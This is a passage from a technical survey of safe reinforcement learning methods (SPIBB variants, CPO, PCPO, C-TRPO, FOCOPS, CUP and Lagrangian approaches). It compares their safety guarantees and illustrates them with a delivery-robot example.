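For a single round of improvement, the guarantee follows from the performance-difference identity. With probability at least $1-\delta$, each estimated value of the baseline is within $e(s,a)V_{\max}$ of the truth, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward in absolute value. The budget therefore limits the error in the new policy's average advantage to $\eta V_{\max}$ at every state. The new policy has a non-negative average advantage in the estimated model, because the improvement step could have kept the baseline. Discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

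$$V_r^\pi(s)-V_r^{\pi_B}(s)\ \ge\ -\frac{\eta V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof needs only the total number of visits, as it does when the safety limit is divided equally. To cover several rounds of improvement, Nadjahi and colleagues need a wider error function and an extra assumption about how errors vary between neighbouring states, and the resulting bound is looser.

In experiments, the method works well even with a budget too large for this guarantee to be informative. The experiments used random problems with 50 states and 4 actions, and baselines of varying quality. The best budgets for the hardest case were between 0.5 and 2, and the main comparisons used 2. At that setting, the one-round bound on the loss is $2V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds the largest possible loss.

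Nadjahi and colleagues measured safety by the average result over the worst 1% of runs. With a strong baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning had one of the best overall averages but did badly in its worst runs. The approximate version of Soft-SPIBB improved on SPIBB on both measures. In the worst 0.1% of runs, it fell slightly below the baseline, but only when the baseline was strong and the dataset had fewer than 20 trajectories. The approximate version took about twice as long as ordinary reinforcement learning and ran faster than SPIBB. The exact program gave slightly better averages and slightly worse safety, and they didn't consider it worth the extra computation.

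They also trained neural networks, which the safety theorems don't cover, to steer a simulated helicopter, with 300 training runs for each setting. With datasets of size 10,000, an ordinary deep Q-network (a neural network trained to estimate action values) scored 0.22 on average. Its worst tenth of runs averaged −1, the penalty for flying too fast. At their best settings, SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB both did better in their worst tenth of runs than the baseline did on average.

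### No worse than the baseline, or within the limit

In this work, "safe" means that the new policy earns about as much reward as the baseline. This doesn't limit safety cost, because a policy can earn more than the baseline by taking more risks. Even if the guarantee also covered safety cost, it would be relative to the baseline rather than to a fixed limit. If the delivery robot's baseline takes both shortcuts, a new policy with just as many bumps meets the guarantee but has twice the permitted number. If the baseline takes no shortcuts, the new policy can't take any either, although the limit allows one.

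Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, apply the baseline promise to reward and cost separately. For one reward and one safety cost, their program at each state is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\quad&\sum_a\pi(a|s)\big[w_rQ_r(s,a)-w_cQ_c(s,a)\big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad&\sum_a e(s,a)\,|\pi(a|s)-\pi_B(a|s)|\le\eta,\\
&\sum_a\pi(a|s)A_r^{\pi_B}(s,a)\ge0,\qquad\sum_a\pi(a|s)A_c^{\pi_B}(s,a)\le0.
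\end{aligned}$$

The user chooses the weights $w_r$ and $w_c$, and the algorithm computes the values and advantages in the estimated model. Maximizing the value of a single objective already keeps its average advantage nonnegative, but with two objectives a large gain in reward could outweigh an increase in cost, so each needs its own constraint. The guarantee applies the Soft-SPIBB bound to reward and cost separately, and the error function grows very little with the number of objectives.

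The cost constraint is the one Sikchi and colleagues use with a risk allowance of zero, so the update can't use any slack the baseline leaves. Suppose the delivery robot takes the first shortcut on half its trips. Taking it more often raises the cost, and taking it less often lowers the reward, so the program rules out both changes. The policy can change only where another mixture of actions is at least as good as the baseline on both cost and reward.

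Satija and colleagues tested the method on 100 random grid worlds, with datasets of 10 to 2,000 trajectories. They counted a failure when the new policy did worse than the baseline on either objective, and they aimed for a failure rate below 10%. Maximizing the weighted sum alone often failed, regardless of dataset size. Adding the advantage constraints helped with large datasets but not with small ones, where the estimated advantages were unreliable. The full method's failure rate stayed below 10% at all dataset sizes, although it failed more often with a budget of 1.0 than with a budget of 0.1.

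Satija and colleagues also used intensive-care records of 20,954 patients with sepsis. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, with a penalty of 10 for each treatment that appeared fewer than 10 times in the training data for that type of patient. They estimated the following scores from patients they had held out of training.

| Method | Survival score, weight on survival only | Rare-treatment cost, weight on survival only | Survival score, equal weights | Rare-treatment cost, equal weights |
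|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own policy | 64.8 | 13.6 | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum alone | 97.7 | 27.6 | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| With advantage constraints | 91.6 | 15.2 | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| With error budget as well | 66.1 | 13.4 | 86.8 | 2.5 |

With all the weight on survival, the full method hardly improved on the doctors. The other methods scored much higher, but they chose rare treatments more often, and the data are least reliable for those treatments. With equal weights, all three methods improved on both measures, and the error budget made no difference to the scores. Satija and colleagues warn that these estimates don't show that the policies are ready for use in a hospital.

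They also sketch how to replace the baseline promise with a fixed limit. Let $\hat J_c$ be the cost in the estimated model and $\xi$ the margin of error for the predicted change. With high probability,

$$J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi_B)+\hat J_c(\pi)-\hat J_c(\pi_B)+\xi.$$

If the right side is at most $d$, the new policy is feasible, even if its constraint cost is higher than the baseline's. Suppose the robot's baseline causes 0.1 bumps per trip and the model predicts that a new policy will add 0.05. With a margin of 0.04, the bound is 0.19 and the robot can adopt the policy. With a margin of 0.06, the bound is 0.21, so the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

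## Linearized limits inside a trust region

Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimization (CPO) can train a neural network that controls a robot with continuous states, which linear programs over visits can't do. The agent runs its current policy, estimates advantages from that experience, and moves to a nearby policy whose predicted safety cost is within the limit.

### One limit for all states together

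The performance-difference identity gives the exact cost of a new policy, but it requires the visits that the new policy will make to each state. CPO uses the visits of the current policy $\pi_k$ instead:

$$\tilde J_c(\pi)=J_c(\pi_k)+\sum_s x^{\pi_k}(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a).$$

The agent can estimate this predicted cost from data it already has. CPO makes the same substitution for reward and chooses the new policy by solving

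$$\max_\pi\ \sum_s x^{\pi_k}(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde J_c(\pi)\le d,\quad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The last condition defines the trust region. At a single state, the KL divergence is $\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}$, which is zero if the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The bar means an average over the states the current policy visits.

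Because the limit is one sum over all states, the robot can take more risk at one junction if it takes less at another. On the original delivery map, safe policy iteration got stuck at 2.5 minutes, with the robot taking each shortcut on half its trips. From there, CPO can raise the probability of the first shortcut and lower that of the second by the same amount. The expected number of bumps stays at 0.2, and each percentage point shifted from the second shortcut to the first adds 0.03 minutes.

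With $\delta=0.01$, the first update moves the probabilities to about 0.57 and 0.43, which saves 2.71 minutes. After ten such updates, the robot takes the first shortcut on more than 99% of its trips and saves almost 4 minutes. The predicted cost is exact at every update because the robot passes both junctions once per trip whatever it does.

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the objective and the predicted cost are linear in the action probabilities. If the trust region limited average total variation, the update would be a linear program, since extra variables can replace the absolute values, as in Soft-SPIBB. KL divergence contains logarithms, so CPO's update isn't a linear program even in a small problem. For neural networks, however, KL has the advantage of being smooth around the current policy, where total variation has a kink.

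### A bound on the cost of the new policy

The error in the predicted cost comes entirely from the change in visits. Let

$$\alpha=\max_s\Big|\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\Big|$$

be the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy at any state, ignoring its sign. Achiam and colleagues prove that

$$J_c(\pi)\ \le\ \tilde J_c(\pi)+\frac{2\gamma\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi_k),$$

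where $\overline{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation between the two policies, averaged over the current policy's visits.

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ counts the discounted steps at which a change in the action probabilities can send the agent to a different next state. At each step, this happens with probability at most the total variation. The other factor bounds the number of discounted steps in the rest of the run, which the change can also affect. Each visit to a different state replaces one expected advantage with another, which changes the total by at most $2\alpha$.

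Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest policy change at any state. The average change is easier to work with because the agent can estimate it from samples. Pinsker's inequality bounds the average total variation by $\sqrt{\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, where $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence.

This suggests an update that really is conservative. It requires

$$\tilde J_c(\pi)+\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)}\ \le\ d,$$

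with an upper bound in place of $\alpha$, which depends on the new policy. If the first policy is feasible and the estimates are exact, every later policy is feasible too.

Keeping the error term in the safety limit forces policy updates to be very small. If $\gamma=0.99$, the upper bound on $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the current policy has a slack of 5, even an update that leaves the predicted cost unchanged must keep its average KL divergence below about 0.000013. This is roughly 800 times smaller than a typical trust region of 0.01. Achiam and colleagues therefore drop the error term and rely on the trust region to keep the error small. This allows much larger steps, but the predicted cost is no longer an upper bound on the true cost.

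### The update for a neural network

Let $\theta$ be the network's parameters, $g$ the gradient of the expected reward at the current parameters $\theta_k$, and $b$ the gradient of the expected safety cost. Let $e=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ be the excess over the limit, which is negative while the policy has slack. For small steps, CPO approximates its update by

$$\max_\theta\ g^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad e+b^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\le0,\quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta.$$

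The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average KL divergence. The first derivatives are zero at the current policy, so the leading term is quadratic. The trust region is an ellipsoid around $\theta_k$, and the safety limit is a plane that may cut through it.

The network may have thousands of parameters, but with one safety limit the solution depends on only two unknown numbers, a price $\lambda$ on safety cost and a price $\omega$ on distance:

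$$\theta^*=\theta_k+\frac1\omega H^{-1}(g-\lambda b).$$

To find them, define $q=g^\top H^{-1}g$, $\rho=g^\top H^{-1}b$ and $\sigma=b^\top H^{-1}b$. If the limit restricts the update, then

$$\lambda=\frac{\rho+\omega e}{\sigma},\qquad \omega=\sqrt{\frac{q-\rho^2/\sigma}{2\delta-e^2/\sigma}}.$$

If the linearized limit doesn't bind, $\lambda=0$ and $\omega=\sqrt{q/(2\delta)}$. This is called the dual solution because it solves for the multipliers $\lambda$ and $\omega$ instead of the policy parameters. CPO computes $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ by the conjugate gradient method, which multiplies vectors by $H$ instead of inverting it.

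For the robot that takes each shortcut half the time, with the two probabilities as parameters, $g=(4,1)$, $b=(0.2,0.2)$, $e=0$ and $H$ is twice the identity matrix. The multiplier on the bump limit is $0.5/0.04=12.5$ minutes per bump. The first shortcut saves 20 minutes per bump and the second saves 5, so the update raises the first probability and lowers the second.

CPO recalculates its Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the safety constraint, at every update from the current gradients and the current excess over the safety limit, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian method adjusts the multiplier gradually. If the robot learns a new behaviour that suddenly makes reward less safe to pursue, CPO adjusts the multiplier for this at the next update.

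The linear approximations may still be slightly wrong, so CPO finishes with a backtracking line search. It tries the full step and keeps shortening it until the sampled estimates of $\tilde J_c$ and the KL divergence satisfy the original constraints. The search corrects the error from treating the neural network as linear in its parameters. It can't correct the error from using state visits from the old policy, because $\tilde J_c$ uses them too.

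Sometimes the current policy is so far over the limit that no point in the trust region meets the linearized constraint. This happens when $e>0$ and $e^2/\sigma>2\delta$. CPO then ignores reward and takes the recovery step

$$\theta^*=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

which lowers the linearized cost as far as the trust region allows, again followed by a line search. After a smaller violation, the normal update still has a solution and brings the predicted cost back within the limit while improving reward where it can.

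Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin. In most of their experiments, the limit applies to the safety cost plus the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task. A second neural network learns to predict this probability. Near misses therefore count toward the limit, which makes the agent more careful, but the size of the margin depends on how good the predictions are.

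### What the worst-case bound assures

To see the error from old visits, change the delivery map so that the main route at the first junction bypasses the second junction half the time. The first shortcut always leads to the second junction. With shortcut probabilities $p$ and $q$, the robot reaches the second junction with probability $(1+p)/2$, so the expected number of bumps is

$$J_c=0.2\,p+0.2\,q\cdot\frac{1+p}{2}=0.2\,p+0.1\,q+0.1\,pq.$$

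A robot that takes no shortcuts reaches the second junction on half its trips. CPO's prediction keeps that fraction fixed, so the predicted cost is $0.2p+0.1q$, with no $pq$ term. Suppose the trust region is wide and limits total variation rather than KL divergence, which would be infinite if the new policy took an action that the old policy never takes.

| Update from no shortcuts | First shortcut | Second shortcut | Predicted bumps | True bumps | Error |
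|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full step | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Half step | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.1125 | 0.0125 |

Under the linearized constraint, the full step appears to meet the limit exactly, but it actually exceeds the limit by a quarter. If the second shortcut saved 4 minutes and the first saved 1, the full step would also have the highest predicted reward. The error is the 0.25 extra visits per trip to the second junction times the 0.2 bumps that the new policy adds per visit. Halving the step halves both numbers, so it cuts the error to a quarter of its original size.

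Smaller steps also let the robot correct itself. After the half step, it measures 0.1125 bumps and finds that it now reaches the second junction more often. It would then predict 0.2375 bumps for the other half of the move and reject that half.

For any update that solves CPO's constrained problem, Achiam and colleagues bound the damage by

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

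With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\alpha$. If $\alpha=0.2$, the bound permits a violation of 280. But if the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)=100$ under any policy, so the bound rules out nothing unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.07. In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues set limits of at most 10 and used $\gamma=0.995$, which raises the term to about $5{,}600\,\alpha$.

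The bound shows that the possible violation shrinks to zero as the trust region shrinks, but it doesn't show that any particular neural-network policy is feasible, or even close. It applies to each update separately. Errors don't accumulate between updates because CPO compares every new policy with the fixed limit $d$, using a new measurement of the current cost. But the bound assumes that these measurements and the advantages are exact, and it doesn't cover recovery steps.

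### Projecting the update and bending the limit

Projection-based CPO (PCPO) separates the pursuit of reward from the safety limit. It first takes the best step for reward within the trust region, ignoring safety, to reach an intermediate point $\theta_{\text{mid}}$. It then moves to the closest point that satisfies the linearized limit. If KL divergence measures closeness, this gives

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_{\text{mid}}-\frac{\max\{0,\ e+b^\top(\theta_{\text{mid}}-\theta_k)\}}{b^\top H^{-1}b}\;H^{-1}b.$$

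PCPO doesn't need a separate recovery step when the current policy is over the limit, because the plane always has a closest point and the same formula still works. If the policy is far over the limit, though, the projected policy may fall outside the trust region, where the linearized cost is less reliable.

PCPO improves reward more slowly than CPO when the limit is tight. Suppose the robot starts by taking each shortcut with probability 0.5, and $\delta=0.01$. The reward step raises the two probabilities to about 0.597 and 0.524. The projection then lowers both by 0.061, to 0.536 and 0.464. The robot gains 0.11 minutes, compared with 0.21 under CPO. Both methods move in the same direction, but PCPO uses part of its step on a change that it then undoes. Milosevic and colleagues report that, in general, PCPO improves stability but further reduces reward.

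Neither method allows for the curvature of the true cost. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a quadratic term to the linearized cost:

$$\hat J_c(\theta)=J_c(\theta_k)+b^\top(\theta-\theta_k)+\tau\,\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2,$$

with the cost and its gradient estimated from samples. They treat the reward in the same way, with the term subtracted. Both functions then have a simple bowl shape, so a standard solver can find the exact solution of the approximate problem.

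In the map with the bypass, the error in the linear prediction is $0.1pq$, which is never more than $0.05(p^2+q^2)$. Any $\tau$ of at least 0.05 therefore makes the surrogate conservative for a robot that starts with no shortcuts. With $\tau=0.05$, the surrogate predicts 0.2625 bumps for the full step, which rules it out. With $\tau=0.01$, the robot could move to probabilities of 0.44 and 1, where the surrogate predicts just under 0.2 bumps but the actual value is 0.232.

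Yu and colleagues allow any positive constant for $\tau$, so their surrogate need not be conservative. They also average it with the surrogates from earlier iterations, which smooths sampling noise but mixes in information about old policies. If the approximate problem has no solution, the algorithm raises the limit by the smallest amount that makes the problem solvable. Finally, it moves the parameters only part of the way to the solution.

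The algorithm can start from an infeasible policy, and Yu and colleagues prove that the parameters converge to a stationary point of the true constrained problem. At such a point, no small permitted change improves the reward to first order. The result doesn't guarantee that the policies during training are feasible.

### A trust region that stays inside the safe set

CPO's trust region has the same shape whether the policy is far from the limit or right next to it. C-TRPO, the method of Milosevic and colleagues, changes the measure of distance so that policies near the limit count as far away. Let $m_k=d-J_c(\pi_k)$ be the slack of the current policy and $m=d-J_c(\pi)$ the slack of the new one. The ideal version adds a barrier to the KL divergence:

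$$\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\beta\Big(m_k\log\frac{m_k}{m}-m_k+m\Big)\le\delta.$$

The barrier is zero if the slack doesn't change, and it grows to infinity as $m$ falls to zero. Every policy in this trust region is therefore feasible for any $\delta$. The formula builds the barrier from $x\log x$, which Milosevic and colleagues used in their experiments, but other functions such as $-\log x$ also work.

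But the ideal version requires the true cost of a policy that the agent hasn't run, which is the original difficulty again. The practical version uses CPO's predicted cost. With $\tilde m=d-\tilde J_c(\pi)$, its barrier is

$$\tilde m\log\frac{\tilde m}{m_k}-\tilde m+m_k,$$

and it is infinite for any policy whose predicted cost is over the limit. For small changes, the two barriers agree closely.

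On the bypass map, with a slack of 0.2, $\beta=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the barrier alone limits the first update to about 0.06 predicted bumps. If the policy moves towards the full step listed in the table, it stops at probabilities of about 0.15 and 0.3, where the true cost is 0.0645. The prediction is still too low, but the true cost is well below the limit.

The practical barrier is weaker close to the limit because it rises only to $m_k$, not to infinity, as the predicted slack approaches zero. Once the current slack is below $\delta/\beta$, here 0.01, the barrier alone no longer stops an update from using up all the predicted slack, and a small prediction error can then push the policy over the limit.

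The barrier also uses part of the trust region, leaving less room to change the policy. The worst-case error is the same as CPO's, except that $\delta$ is replaced by $\delta$ minus the barrier term. As $\beta$ falls to zero, the method becomes CPO, and as $\beta$ grows, it allows smaller increases in predicted cost. If estimation errors push the policy over the limit, C-TRPO minimizes cost alone until the cost falls below a chosen fraction of the limit (80% in the experiments). Without this gap between the threshold and the limit, a policy that starts unsafe can get stuck at the limit.

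Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealized version with exact gradients and infinitely small steps stays safe throughout training. This version also converges to the best feasible policy, provided the parameters can represent every policy smoothly. The barrier doesn't change which policy is best, because it is part of the distance measure, not the reward.

### Limiting the chance of an expensive run

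All these methods limit only the average cost of a run. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) instead limits the probability that the total cost $C$ of a run exceeds $d$, requiring $\Pr(C>d)\le\varepsilon$. This is known in finance as a value-at-risk constraint.

Counting the runs that exceed $d$ gives a poor training signal when $\varepsilon$ is small, because such runs are rare. The method, called Canary, uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\varsigma$ of the total cost. Cantelli's inequality says that, for any distribution and any $z>0$,

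$$\Pr(C-\mu\ge z)\le\frac{\varsigma^2}{\varsigma^2+z^2}.$$

Setting $z=d-\mu$ and requiring the right side to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\mu+\varsigma\sqrt{\frac1\varepsilon-1}\ \le\ d.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.02$ the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. This condition is a conservative surrogate for the probability limit, and no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter for all distributions. It can still be very strict for a particular distribution. For example, a delivery robot that always takes the first shortcut and never the second has a mean of 0.2 bumps and a standard deviation of 0.4. It can never have more than one bump, but it meets the condition only if the limit is at least $0.2+7\times0.4=3$ bumps.

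To use CPO's machinery, Tangri and Calliess have to write the variance in terms of costs at individual steps. They add the cost so far, $y_t$, to the state. Without discounting, a new cost $c_t$ raises the square of the running total by

$$(y_t+c_t)^2-y_t^2=c_t^2+2y_tc_t.$$

The sum of these increases over a run is $C^2$. The agent can estimate advantages for $C^2$ just as it does for $C$, and compute the variance from the averages of $C$ and $C^2$. The update has the same form as CPO's, with one linearized limit for the Cantelli condition and another that keeps the mean of $C$ below $d$.

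If no nearby policy meets the limit on the predicted mean, Canary lowers that mean. If a nearby policy can meet the mean limit but none can meet the Cantelli condition, Canary moves towards meeting the condition while respecting the mean limit. It optimizes for reward only when a nearby policy can meet both.

The guarantee for a single update is loose, as in CPO. The bound on the worst-case violation again has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator, and some of its terms also grow as $1/\varepsilon$. Tangri and Calliess note that the bound leaves out errors in the estimated advantages and averages, and that no type of update guarantees meeting the probability limit. Part of their argument for the method is that its estimates don't get noisier as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. This holds when most runs have some safety cost, but if nearly all have none, the mean and variance are hard to estimate too.

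### Finite steps that lower risk

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, prove improvement guarantees for steps of finite size. They measure risk with a learned function, valued between 0 and 1, that combines how soon and how badly a policy will violate its constraints. When the gradients for increasing reward and lowering risk conflict, the method removes the part of each that opposes the other, then follows a weighted sum of what remains.

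They prove that one such step raises the expected reward and lowers the risk if the gradients are exact and don't point in exactly opposite directions, and if the step size is below $1/(2L)$, where $L$ is the larger of two constants that bound how fast the gradients change. They also prove that, under a further assumption about the risk gradient, the policy comes close to the lowest possible risk after finitely many iterations and stays there.

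Neither theorem includes a limit $d$, so a policy whose risk falls at every step may still exceed the limit for most of training. The second theorem also concerns reaching the lowest risk, whereas a CMDP allows any policy within the limit.

The difference matters for the delivery robot if risk is measured by expected bumps. If the robot starts by taking each shortcut half the time, the method raises the probability of the first shortcut and lowers the probability of the second by a larger amount, so the robot saves time and has fewer bumps. Once the robot has stopped using the second shortcut, it can save more time only by accepting more bumps, so the two gradients point in opposite directions. Hao and colleagues' method then follows only the risk gradient, and the robot gives up the first shortcut too, even though it could have kept the full 4-minute saving within the limit of 0.2 bumps.

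## First-order methods that avoid the constrained subproblem

CPO solves a constrained problem at every update, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. For a network with a million parameters, the Fisher information matrix $H$ has a trillion entries. CPO never stores $H$, but it multiplies vectors by it many times per update. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, trace CPO's errors to limited samples, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the approximate inversion of $H$. When these errors produce a policy that violates the constraints, CPO has to use later updates to correct it.

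First-order methods put the safety cost into an ordinary training loss and follow its gradient. They need neither $H$ nor a linear program at each state, and they can use the same optimizers and small batches used to train other large networks. A second safety limit adds one more term to the loss, whereas CPO needs an extra inner optimization to find several multipliers.

Most of these methods build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which replaces the trust region with clipping. Let $u=\pi_\theta(a|s)/\pi_k(a|s)$ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. PPO maximizes the average of

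$$\min\big\{u\,A_r,\ \mathrm{clip}(u,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_r\big\}.$$

With a clipping parameter of $\epsilon=0.2$, making a good action more than 20% more likely than under the old policy doesn't increase the objective further, which discourages large policy changes. The data still come from states the old policy visited, so these methods have the same prediction error as CPO when an update changes which states the agent reaches.

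### A price that rises too late

The Lagrangian method alternates between improving $J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)$ and adjusting the penalty $\lambda$. On the original delivery map, any penalty between 5 and 20 minutes per bump gives the best feasible policy. The robot takes both shortcuts if the penalty is below that range and takes neither if it is above.

Suppose the penalty per bump starts at 0 and the robot always adopts the best policy for the current penalty, skipping a shortcut when taking it is equally good. It first takes both shortcuts and causes 0.4 bumps, 0.2 over the limit. With a step size of 5, the penalty rises by $5\times0.2=1$ per update. The first five policies all cause twice the permitted number of bumps.

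| Step size | Price at successive updates | Policies over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, … | The first five |
| 50 | 0, 10, 10, … | The first |
| 150 | 0, 30, 0, 30, … | Every second one |

A larger step size shortens the delay, but with a step size of 150 the multiplier overshoots. The robot avoids both shortcuts, the multiplier falls back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. Starting the multiplier at 10 would avoid every violation, but choosing that value requires knowing how many minutes a bump is worth. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) needed a time-consuming grid search to find a good starting multiplier and step size for the Lagrangian method they tested in *IPO*.

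The method does control the average cost over training. Each update raises $\lambda$ by at least $\alpha(J_c(\pi_k)-d)$, because the maximum with zero can only increase the result. Adding up $K$ updates from $\lambda_0=0$ gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_K}{\alpha K}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess shrinks to zero. With a step size of 5, the robot's average excess is 0.2 bumps after 5 updates and 0.01 after 100. But cautious policies can offset unsafe ones in this average, which they can't do in cost regret.

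The policies may also never converge. If the limit is 0.3 bumps, the best policy always takes the first shortcut and takes the second on half its trips. With a step size of 5, the Lagrange multiplier eventually alternates between 4.5 and 5, and the robot alternates between taking both shortcuts and taking only the first. On average, these policies cause 0.3 bumps and save 4.5 minutes, which is optimal, but every second policy causes 0.4 bumps, which is above the limit. The Lagrangian guarantee therefore covers the average over training, or the policy they converge to if they do converge, but not each update.

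### FOCOPS: one multiplier for all states

FOCOPS, the method of Zhang, Vuong and Ross, starts from CPO's constrained problem but treats the action probabilities as free variables instead of outputs of a network. Put a price $\lambda$ on predicted safety cost and a price $\tau$ on KL divergence. The reward, cost and divergence terms all weight each state by the old policy's visits, so the visits cancel and each state has its own problem:

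$$\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\ \sum_a\pi(a|s)\big[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\lambda A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]-\tau\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives the target policy

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\Big(\frac{A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\lambda A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The Lyapunov method's closed form has a similar exponential, but its $\lambda$ varies by state. At the policy where safe policy iteration gets stuck, $\lambda$ is 20 at the first junction and 5 at the second. FOCOPS uses 12.5 at both. With this multiplier, the first shortcut has a net gain of $4-2.5=1.5$ minutes and the second has a net loss of $2.5-1=1.5$ minutes, so the robot shifts from the second shortcut to the first, as it does under CPO. But FOCOPS lacks the Lyapunov constraint's protection against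 large updates.

FOCOPS then trains the network towards the target by minimizing the average KL divergence between them. At each state, this divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_k)-\frac1\tau\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s)\big[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\lambda A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]+\log Z(s).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it disappears from the gradient. Computing the gradient therefore doesn't require $Z(s)$, which is a difficult integral when actions are continuous. The agent can estimate the rest of the gradient from its recorded actions, weighting each by the ratio $u$.

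In theory, FOCOPS finds both multipliers by solving a dual problem at each update, but in practice it fixes $\tau$ and adjusts $\lambda$ by the Lagrangian rule, with an optional cap. The exact derivative for $\lambda$ also includes the predicted change in cost under the target policy. FOCOPS drops this term on the grounds that the target is close to the current policy, but the term would let the multiplier respond before a violation.

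For example, suppose the robot takes each shortcut half the time and $\lambda=0$. The current cost equals the limit, so the simplified rule leaves $\lambda$ at 0. With $\tau=1.5$, the target takes the first shortcut on about 94% of trips and the second on 66%, causing 0.32 bumps. FOCOPS limits the violation, but doesn't prevent it, by ignoring samples from states where the policy has already moved too far and stopping the update when the average divergence exceeds $\delta$.

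CPO's worst-case bound holds for each FOCOPS update if the current policy is feasible and the new policy is the exact target. The bound doesn't cover the network fitted to that target or the simplified multiplier. The method is easy to tune, though. In tests on simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues found that removing the cap on $\lambda$ lowered performance by only 0.3% on average, and that values of $\tau$ other than the best one lowered it by 7.4%.

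### CUP: improvement, then projection

The CPO bound assumes exact advantages. Deep reinforcement learning usually estimates them by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which for safety cost uses

$$\hat A_{c,t}=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\eta)^l\big[c_{t+l}+\gamma V_c(s_{t+l+1})-V_c(s_{t+l})\big].$$

The estimate relies on the learned value function after one step when $\eta=0$, and uses the costs observed over the rest of the run when $\eta=1$. Intermediate values balance errors in the value function against noise in the observed costs.

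*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* extends the bound to these estimates. Its method, CUP, predicts a new policy's cost from GAE, and the bound on the prediction error simplifies to

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(1-\eta)\big(1+\gamma\eta(|\mathcal S|-1)\big)\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_c$ is the largest expected size of the bracketed term in the GAE formula, and the average total variation uses state weights that depend on $\eta$. At $\eta=0$, the bound has the same form as CPO's. *CUP* claimed an improvement by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in an earlier preprint (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022), but the published version drops that claim.

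For positive $\eta$, the bound grows with the number of states. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\eta=0.95$ and 1,000 states, the factor that depends on $\eta$ is about 47, compared with 1 at $\eta=0$. When states are continuous, there are infinitely many of them, so the bound is vacuous. The theorem is useful for understanding how GAE enters the prediction, but it provides no guarantee for the robot controllers that use GAE.

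Each CUP update has two steps. The first maximizes predicted reward minus a penalty $\alpha_k\sqrt{\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ for moving away from the current policy, without regard to safety. The second finds the policy closest to this intermediate one that satisfies

$$\tilde J_c^{\mathrm{GAE}}(\pi)+\beta_k\sqrt{\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\|\pi)}\ \le\ d,$$

where $\tilde J_c^{\mathrm{GAE}}$ is the predicted cost. PCPO also improves and then projects, but it uses a linearized limit and the matrix $H$. CUP uses gradients for both steps and keeps a distance term in the safety limit. If $\beta_k$ is large enough to cover the worst-case prediction error and the estimates are exact, every projected policy is feasible. As with CPO, that much caution would make the updates tiny.

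The published theorem covers every update, and its bound on the violation is proportional to $\beta_k$, which the paper suggests shrinking to zero. This bound can't hold in general. At $\beta_k=0$ it would rule out any violation, but the projection then enforces only the predicted cost. On the map with the bypass, a policy can have a predicted cost of exactly 0.2 bumps and a true cost of 0.25.

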